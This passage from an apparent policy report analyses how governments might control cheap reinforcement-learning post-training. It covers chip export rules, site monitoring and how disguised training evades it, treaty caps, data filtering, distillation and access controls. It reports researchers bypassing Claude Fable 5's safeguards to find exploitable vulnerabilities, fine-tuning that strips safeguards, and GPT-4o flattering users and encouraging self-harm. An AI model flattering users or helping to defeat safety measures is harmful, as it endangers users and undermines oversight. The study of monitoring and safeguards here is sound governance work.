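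Moonshot depends more on rented chips, mostly abroad. It usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027 instead of in January. Officials could still grant licences, so the cut-off may not be complete. Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe, but the rule applies there too once a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP.

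The decisions companies have already made are firmer evidence. Moonshot's Indonesian deal was abandoned, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Both accounts are press reports, but they show that the rule has disrupted supply. It's too early to see any effect on the quality of Chinese models.

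Moonshot's forecast fits Kyle Chan's view that limits on rented computing mainly slow the pre-training of flagship models, while defences against distillation slow post-training. Z.AI's releases fit this view less well, because distillation defences reportedly delayed its flagship, while GLM-5.4, an intermediate model built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, came out in late November. A flagship also needs post-training before release, so both measures can delay the same model.

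Blocking one source of training data may also send developers to another. Someone familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

### Chinese chips and existing stock

Chinese developers also have chips that the new rule can't take away. Before the controls began, DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s, the predecessor to the H100. An A100 has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed, so this cluster could in theory repeat the computation for R1 in about two days. Companies stockpiled H800s while they could still buy them. Somala estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference because older chips stay useful for it. Smugglers have also brought some chips into China.

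Huawei's chips are the main domestic alternative. Somala reports that DeepSeek got the Ascend 910C to run models at 60% of the H100's speed, and that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of these chips in 2025. If Huawei met that target, the chips could generate as much text as 60,000 H100s, about 80 times what fits below the rental limit. They could produce a large supply of rollouts, though companies would also want to use them to serve customers.

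Training on domestic chips is less proven. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. The Straits Times says DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is training its next Qwen models on chips designed in-house. Neither project has yet shown that domestic chips can match Nvidia's in a frontier pre-training run.

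The supply of memory may determine how many such chips China can make. According to RAND, the planned memory controls were reported in July 2024, five months before they took effect, and Chinese companies probably stockpiled enough memory to keep making chips for a while. Once those stocks run out, the memory controls could affect inference and RL more than limits on arithmetic speed do. The November rule also gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to treat Chinese-designed chips as uncontrolled, which makes it harder for Chinese designers to rely on factories abroad, as Huawei did when TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted processors for it.

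Critics say the controls speed up China's move to its own hardware. Zhang Yi, who runs the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the shift would become "irreversible" once domestic chips and software worked well together. Chan expects American models to extend their lead in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to restrictions later. RAND argued in 2025 that the controls on chip-making equipment were causing Huawei to fall further behind.

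As critics say, the rule gives Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips. But if Triolo is right that the immediate problem is supply, more orders won't quickly produce more working chips. The risk for the United States is greater over several years, because steady orders would pay for factories and software that make later controls less effective.

More efficient training methods also weaken a fixed limit on compute. RAND reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued and the bureau kept the limit at 12 million TPP, two years from now the limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training as it does today. American developers would benefit from the same improvements, so they could keep their lead.

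### Pre-training, RL and mass deployment

The controls affect pre-training most. Training a frontier base model takes thousands of fast chips working together for months, and Chinese developers have no proven substitute for Nvidia hardware at that scale. But the controls can't take away the base models these developers already have. They mainly delay the next generation, by perhaps six months or more if Moonshot's forecast is right, and by less if officials grant licences or the H200 sales are large.

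The effect of chip export controls on RL depends on how much RL a developer wants to do. A first round on an existing base model needs little enough compute to stay below the rental limit or run on old stockpiles, and most of the work can be done on chips built for inference. RL on the scale of Grok 4 competes with pre-training for the same hardware, and even if domestic chips generate the rollouts, the model updates still need chips with fast arithmetic. A shortage of pre-training compute also limits RL indirectly, because the gains from RL will run out sooner for a developer that can't train a larger base model.

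When a model is widely deployed, the controls limit how many people can use it and how much work it does for them. At 10% of peak speed, 757 H100s running a model with 32 billion active parameters would generate about 100 billion tokens a day. That is enough for 2.5 million people using 40,000 tokens each, or about 20,000 programmers whose automated assistants use 5 million each. Companies can add domestic chips and H20s inside China, and one founder told AFP that the restrictions had barely affected businesses that build AI into their products. Developers such as Moonshot have a harder choice because they must divide their chips between serving customers and generating rollouts for the next model.

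## What monitoring of computing sites can detect

Export controls determine who gets advanced chips, but they don't show what anyone does with them. To enforce a rule about training, a government has to monitor the sites where the chips run. Monitoring could plausibly detect a frontier pre-training run, but it is much less likely to detect a small RL run, which needs few chips and mostly looks like ordinary use of a model.

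### Four questions

A monitor may want to know where the chips are, who is using them and for what kind of work, and whether that work breaks a rule.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 fall in the uncertain range. A small run can also take place inside a large, known data centre.

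Cloud companies know who their customers are because they bill them. But a customer doing a small amount of reinforcement learning looks much like thousands of others with ordinary purposes, so a customer's name alone is seldom a reason to investigate.

The evidence needed to show a violation depends on the rule. To enforce a FLOP limit, a monitor has to add up the compute for the whole run. To enforce a ban on training for a dangerous skill, someone has to read the training tasks or test the finished model, because power use doesn't reveal whether a model is being trained on chemistry or tax law. In both cases the monitor first has to recognise that training is happening, which is the step RL complicates most.

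### Why RL looks like serving users

In pre-training, every chip helps update the weights, but an RL run spends much of its time on inference, as a company serving users does. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports timings for the first 60 steps of GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. Rollouts, in which the model generates answers, took 49% of the time, and 58% when the answers were longer.

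Many developers, like Prime Intellect with INTELLECT-3, generate rollouts and update the weights on separate chips. A monitor attached to one of the rollout chips would correctly report inference, even though that inference is part of training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single system that both generates rollouts and serves customers. Scoring can also run outside the GPU cluster, as it did on ordinary processors for *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model.

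RL leaves a distinctive trace because the machines that generate rollouts keep receiving new weights, while a company that only serves users changes its model far less often. Monitoring a whole site, including the traffic between groups of chips, is therefore more likely to detect RL than monitoring each chip separately.

### How accurately monitors recognise training

Ansari reports that earlier classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from data on power, network traffic and processor activity when operators cooperated. Three studies from 2026 look at newer hardware or operators who try to hide their work.

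*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, where the operator's software can't falsify the reading. Training stood out mainly because the weight update draws less power than the steps around it.

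*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole site. The chips in a large pre-training run stop about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks.

| Study | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy |
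| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of large runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

Accuracy falls when operators disguise their work. In the hardest cases, detection dropped to 43% with the built-in readings and 48% with the probe, although an extra test brought the probe's detection rate back to at least 98%. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that hiding from the site meter would take roughly two to four times as much compute to get the same training result.

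When few of a site's jobs are training runs, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work. If a site ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them training runs, the classifier would catch 99 of those but also flag about 300 other jobs, so three in four alarms would be false.

These results provide little evidence about RL. Neither chip-level study lists RL among the kinds of training tested, and the simulation covers only conventional training and fine-tuning. The classifiers might well detect the chips that update the weights, since RL also involves weight updates, but they have no obvious way to distinguish rollouts from answers to customers.

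A site meter is even less suited to detecting small runs. In the simulated data centre, one large job took 90% of the AI chips' peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs counted as background. A 512-chip RL run at a site with 10,000 similar chips would use about 5% of the capacity, so it would also count as background.

### Proving that a site runs only inference

A monitor can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU while it generated text, read prompts or sat idle, then checked later activity against those recordings. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

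This is the closest anyone has come to proving that a chip does only inference, but the test used a single chip and a 168-million-parameter model. At the test's error rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a permitted activity, constant alarms will make the mistake obvious, but if it includes training, the monitor can miss later training without any warning.

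Even a perfect version would prove only that the monitored chip had not trained a model. Someone could still use the chip's output as rollouts and update the weights on other chips. To rule out RL, a monitor would have to cover every chip capable of the update (128 in INTELLECT-3's case) or trace where the generated text went.

Secure logs could provide more direct evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that could certify facts about a training run, including how much RL a developer performed. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. He also cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Detailed logging is possible on existing chips, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one method that adds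 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

### Provider records and customer checks

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how they are connected. Ansari classes this source of information as available now and reports that Heim and colleagues rate it "highly feasible". Egan and Heim propose that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

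An H100 running at 40% of peak speed needs about 7 million hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. A warning triggered at a tenth of that, 700,000 hours, would barely catch INTELLECT-3, even if its test runs are counted, and would miss DeepSeek's R1, which took 147,000 hours. A warning at 100,000 hours would catch R1, but also any company that kept a dozen H100s busy for a year. Provider records also leave out companies that own their chips, and if a customer splits a run among several providers, each can see only its own part.

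Customer checks, which are already expected for some data centres under the November 2026 export rule, work best when a rule depends on who the customer is. They are less useful for finding out what the customer intends to do.

Hosted training is easier to monitor. A service such as Tinker runs the training itself, so the provider can see which base model a customer is changing and how many tokens the job uses. A reporting duty for these services could cover many small RL runs without relying on guesses from power readings. It would not cover developers who rent chips directly and install their own software.

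### Registers, location checks and chip design

A chip register lists who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Inspectors could use it to notice missing chips, but it doesn't show how anyone uses the others.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner claims. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This could expose smuggled shipments, some of which contain 10,000 chips. It does not affect RL on legally owned chips in a permitted country.

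The US Chip Security Act would write chip-security duties into law. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). By November the Senate had added it to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, Congress was still considering location trackers (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). That day the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress had not yet passed that package, so the act was not yet law.

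Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional committee's press release, says the act requires location verification. ZDNet Korea says that the act doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and that existing business practices can count as a security mechanism. Both could be right if the Commerce Department must arrange for checks but companies can choose the method.

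Time-limited licences would go further, because a chip would stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits on each chip count down a usage allowance and take up less than 1% of the chip's area. A regulator could use this to stop an unauthorised pre-training run. But an allowance large enough for a normal business would also cover a small RL run, since the circuits count operations without detecting what they are used for.

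Limits on the links between chips are meant to produce hardware that can run models but can't easily train them. Low-communication training methods already make these limits less effective for pre-training, and generating rollouts hardly requires fast links. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that generates rollouts on machines outside the training cluster's fast network, with each machine fetching the latest weights itself. In reinforcement learning, the limits would therefore mainly slow the weight update.

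### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can answer questions that sensors can't, because they can read the training code and look at the tasks. The main obstacle to inspection is the number of sites. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors would probably have many more sites to visit under a regime that covered small clusters of chips.

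Insiders may know about a training run that leaves no useful physical trace. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports on a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The bill covers illegal chip exports, but a government could offer similar rewards for reports of illegal training.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person involved had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of exposure would be 78% for a project with 150 people and 20% for one with 22, the number of authors on the INTELLECT-3 report. Staff must also recognise that the work is illegal before they can report it as a violation, and this is less obvious for a routine RL run than for a secret data centre.

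The ratings below are a rough judgement based on this evidence.

| Tool | Frontier pre-training | Small post-training run |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Strong for rented chips | Weak, except for hosted training |
| Customer checks | Useful | Weak |
| Chip register | Strong | Weak |
| Location checks | Useful against smuggling | Very weak |
| Time-limited licences | Potentially strong, but not ready | Weak |
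| Limits on links | Moderate and declining | Very weak |
| Power and chip readings | Promising | Untested for RL |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong at any one site, but there are too many sites |
| Whistleblower rewards | Useful | Moderate at best |

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six tools because no single one is reliable. Under this scheme, operators declare what their chips do, and inspectors check that each model came from the declared code and data and that its test results are genuine. Inspectors also look for undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres.

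| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep logs of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Trusted computers rerun some of the declared work, and inspectors check that the total matches the site's power use | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
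| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that combining several would cover the weak points of each. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve open problems such as proving from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

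This scheme suits RL better than a simple classifier does. A developer has to declare how it produced a model, including any RL rollouts. An inspector can start from the finished model and work backwards, without recognising every rollout from a chip's power use.

But Baker and colleagues deliberately limit the scheme to thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours in two months, nearly 20 times what DeepSeek used for R1's post-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends excluding as many as possible of the chips that couldn't support a large training run. This spares people with personal computers and works well for pre-training, but the excluded chips may be enough for useful RL.

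### A draft treaty with caps on training

Scher and colleagues do try to cover small runs in their proposed treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a technical body would carry it out.

The draft treaty bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. The lower cap mainly concerns existing models, because countries can't recall weights already public. For runs of 10²² FLOP or more, a developer must submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. The treaty explicitly counts RL as training.

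The treaty would require any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to move to a declared site within 120 days, unless it is already at one. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed this limit. Governments would keep a register of these clusters, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor the sites continuously with cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If they couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The treaty would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research into more efficient training.

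The table compares the caps with the RL and post-training estimates from earlier sections. Each run is counted as further training of an existing model.

| Run | Estimated compute | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Small run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 10²⁰ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Worked example with 32 billion parameters | 1.7×10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
| R1-Zero | 1.3×10²² to 6×10²² FLOP | Needs approval |
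| Cursor's share of Composer 2.5, as an illustration | 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of Grok 4, by Ord's estimate | 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned |

The caps would stop RL on the scale of today's leading companies but would not by themselves stop a repeat of R1-Zero. DeepSeek couldn't train V3 again from scratch, because that took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but anyone who already had the model could apply to do the same RL. The outcome would depend on the inspectors and the list of approved techniques.

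The limit of 16 H100s also fits the cap on new training better than the cap on post-training. Under Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the new-training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, they would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ in about ten weeks. An unregistered cluster could therefore break the post-training rule within a few months, and governments would have to learn of it from an insider or through intelligence.

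Better algorithms would make the limits obsolete unless governments kept lowering them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control after two years, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Scher and colleagues also see a major risk to the treaty in new methods that make better use of fine-tuning or inference, partly because such methods could appear with little warning. They therefore propose restricting research, which they consider regrettable but necessary.

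### Privacy, secrecy and older chips

The monitoring tools that reveal the least about a customer also reveal the least about RL. A power meter doesn't expose personal data, model weights or training tasks. An inspector checking which skills a model is learning has to see the tasks and the scoring, which may include medical records or a company's most valuable trade secrets. The draft treaty would give the technical body's staff supervised access to all training data for runs above 10²² FLOP. The body would also share information about declared runs with both the American and Chinese governments, so developers could reasonably fear that their methods would reach competitors.

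Baker and colleagues suggest analysing data without revealing it to the inspectors, vetting every sensor, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also exempt small users, which protects most people's privacy but leaves out most of the organisations that can do RL only because it is now cheap.

Scher and colleagues accept that some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger data centres and use them remotely. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to check, but universities and small companies would depend more on whoever runs those data centres.

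Chips already in use lack the security features that the strongest proposals need. Scher and colleagues think governments could retrofit these chips in one to two years once the features exist and the chips are registered. External power sensors could be installed sooner, but someone would still have to find the chips and gain access to the building. Until then, older chips would remain the hardest to monitor, and they are fast enough to generate rollouts.

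## Control over base models and access to them

A small RL run may escape every monitor, but it has to start from somebody's base model. This suggests another place to apply control. If post-training is cheap and pre-training is not, a government could leave alone the thousands of organisations that post-train models and deal with the few that make strong base models. The argument has three premises:

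1. Few organisations can make a strong base model.
2. What post-training can achieve depends on the quality of the base model.
3. The makers can withhold the weights, or access to the finished model.

The first premise holds for now, since perhaps only one or two dozen organisations can do this work. But no single government has authority over all of them, and most of those that publish strong open weights are Chinese. The second premise fits most of the public evidence. Short RL runs seem mainly to draw out abilities that the base model already has, and Khatri and colleagues got better results from a larger base model than from better settings on a small one. The third premise is weak because it holds only for models whose weights are unpublished.

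### The models already released

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. Even if Hugging Face deleted the file, existing copies would still work.

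A rule adopted today would therefore leave DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.3 and other released models available to everyone. Better post-training will also get more out of the same weights, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Control over base models can only slow how quickly public models improve. It comes too late for a dangerous skill that a public model nearly has, though it could still matter for one that needs a better base model.

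The supply of new open models depends largely on decisions in China. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reported that the talks also covered open models. Chinese developers were still releasing strong open models that autumn. If Beijing imposed limits, it would do so for its own reasons, and the limits would restrict the spread of base models more than any American rule could.

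### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can offer a new model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. During the first stage, it can see what people use the model for, correct faults and decide against publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues list this kind of staged release among the main open problems in the field, since developers still have to work out how to do it well. Toner proposes limited waits before newly dangerous capabilities are released, which would make such a stage mandatory.

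In the early stage, the developer learns only how people use the model while they are being watched. To find out what outsiders could train the model to do, the developer would also have to try some RL of its own.

Competition limits how long a developer can usefully delay releasing a model's weights. If one company holds back its weights for six months and another releases the weights of an equally good model after two, the first company has delayed the spread of that capability by two months and lost users to its competitor. A longer delay requires agreement among the leading open developers, which today are American and Chinese companies.

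### Removing hazardous data before training

A developer can also remove text on a hazardous subject from the pre-training data, so that the published model never learns the dangerous material. Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests or by suppressing knowledge it already has. Further training can undo most of these later safeguards within a few hundred steps.

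The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training text. A milder filter passed the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a small classifier, which kept roughly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

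The group then tested the models on harmless biology questions used as a proxy for related dangerous knowledge. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

To see whether the gap would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly weakened the post-training safeguards.

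This is encouraging, but the test was small. It used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pre-training and took 17 hours on two H200s, or about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The experiment shows that filtering can withstand an attack on a hobbyist's budget, but it provides little evidence about an organisation that can spend $38,000 on a run. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with the question, and no safeguard in the study withstood every kind of attack.

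Later studies disagree about how much filtering achieves:

- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as the most durable safeguard so far. In its own experiments on models of proteins, removing viral proteins from the data mainly hurt performance on tasks about viruses, and did so more in larger models.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as it did after filtering alone.
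- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear under different test conditions, so that filtering may add little or no protection by itself.

Part of the trouble is that researchers measure durability in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models. Until researchers agree on tests like these, a developer's claim that its filtered model is safe to publish deserves caution.

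Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It does less for narrow topics, or for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. One attempt to filter data for gpt-oss had little effect. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. That is a problem because hacking is also one of the dangerous skills that cheap RL improves most. Filtering looks more promising in biology, where the missing facts matter and RL is harder to use because a program can't easily score a laboratory procedure.

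The strongest objection is the loss to legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too many documents rather than too few, and many of those they discarded were harmless. A model that knows little virology is less useful to people who develop vaccines. A developer could offer them an unfiltered model through its own servers, but they would lose the benefits of open weights.

### Keeping closed weights secure

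If a company's weights leak, its model becomes open even though the company never decided to release it. A thief could post-train the model cheaply, so the company has to protect the base model and every intermediate version as well as the product it sells.

The size of a large model's weights makes them harder to steal. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. If the machines that hold it can send out no more than 10 megabits per second, copying the weights would take over 18 days, during which someone might notice. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text per second, enough to serve many customers. Such a limit works only if it covers every route out of the building, including staff who could carry out a copy. Letting fewer people handle the weights also slows research.

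As Ord argues, stolen weights are somewhat less valuable when inference is expensive, except to someone who wants only a few answers. Their value also falls with time, because open models match leading closed ones on most measures within a few months, and a thief can then download something as good. Those months are still worth protecting because defenders use them to prepare for a new capability, and a theft on the day a company finishes a model would take that time away.

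### Making distillation harder

A competitor without access to a model's weights can still copy some of its ability by training on its outputs. Developers' main defences are to hide the model's intermediate reasoning, look for accounts that behave like data collectors, and limit how much each account can use the model.

Hiding the reasoning makes each answer less useful for training a student model, because the answer contains the result but not the steps. OpenAI's experience suggests that competitors want those steps. VOA reports that the company disrupted an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Anthropic also says it detected and disrupted the campaigns it described in September. Both companies are reporting on their own successes, and neither can count the attempts it didn't detect.

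Detection would have to be very good to keep a competitor from getting enough training data. Anthropic alleges nearly 200 million exchanges in those campaigns. If it had blocked 99% of them, nearly 2 million would still have got through, more than twice the 800,000 samples in R1's second round of fine-tuning. Account limits alone don't solve this, because a large campaign can use many accounts. Even if defences were perfect, competitors could still use open models as teachers.

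Access controls also burden legitimate users. When a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can't check how it arrived at an answer. A safety researcher who samples a model hundreds of times per question may look much like someone collecting training data. In March 2026 Anthropic added code to Claude Code, its programming tool, that tried to detect whether a user was in China or linked to a Chinese AI company. After a developer found the code, Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool, and Anthropic said it would remove the check, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*. Secret checks like this can make users wonder what else the software reports.

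### Rules for hosted fine-tuning

A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, as Thinking Machines does with Tinker, can check who they are, refuse certain jobs and test the result before handing it over. It has more control if it keeps the weights. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the new version stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can withdraw it later. Tinker's customers train open models and can download the resulting weights, after which Thinking Machines no longer controls them.

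Providers of fine-tuning services can't catch every weakened safeguard by reading the customer's training data. *Deep Ignorance* showed that some post-training safeguards fail after further training on ordinary text, so a customer with innocent purposes can make a model less safe by accident. Casper and colleagues note that several studies of weakened safeguards used companies' own fine-tuning services. To catch these failures, a provider has to test the finished model. The cost is small for one job but adds up across thousands of small ones.

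There is little public evidence on how well such checks work. Customers can avoid them by renting chips and using free software such as Prime Intellect's, but that takes engineering skill that many would-be misusers lack, so the checks would still stop some of them. The checks also intrude on legitimate customers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records, for example, has good reason not to want the provider to read them. A reasonable rule might require proof of identity from all customers and closer inspection only for large jobs or hazardous subjects.

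### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a closed model. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Fortune (2026) reported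 that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, even though the letter didn't require it to cut off Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order denied Anthropic's customers a capability that anyone could still get by downloading Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government hasn't published its own evidence.

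Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions claimed as legal authority for the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had not used either provision this way before. It had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three earlier opinions it had advised that remote access to software is not an export. The November rule on rented chips raises much the same doubt. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

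On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests.

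The order stopped access within hours, but nationality was a poor basis for restricting it. Many customers reach a model through other software, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company might have to check every employee, contractor and automated tool that could send the model a request. The exemption for Mythos 5 was more workable because it covered a short list of organisations. Governments can probably control access this way for a few hundred approved users, but not for a product like Fable 5, which was meant for hundreds of millions.

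### The case for open models

The shutdown also shows what users gain from open weights. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost access to it overnight, with no chance to object. No government or company could have cut off a business running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". If a few companies hold all the strong models and officials decide who may use them, those companies and officials have a great deal of power over everyone else.

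Openness also helps safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model near the frontier. Rosati and colleagues could challenge *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues had published the paper's models. Outsiders cannot test a closed developer's claims about training data in the same way.

Some American companies have switched to Chinese open models to save money, and Semafor notes that Beijing presents such models as a development tool for lower-income countries. Limits on open weights would leave these users with more expensive services that they don't control.

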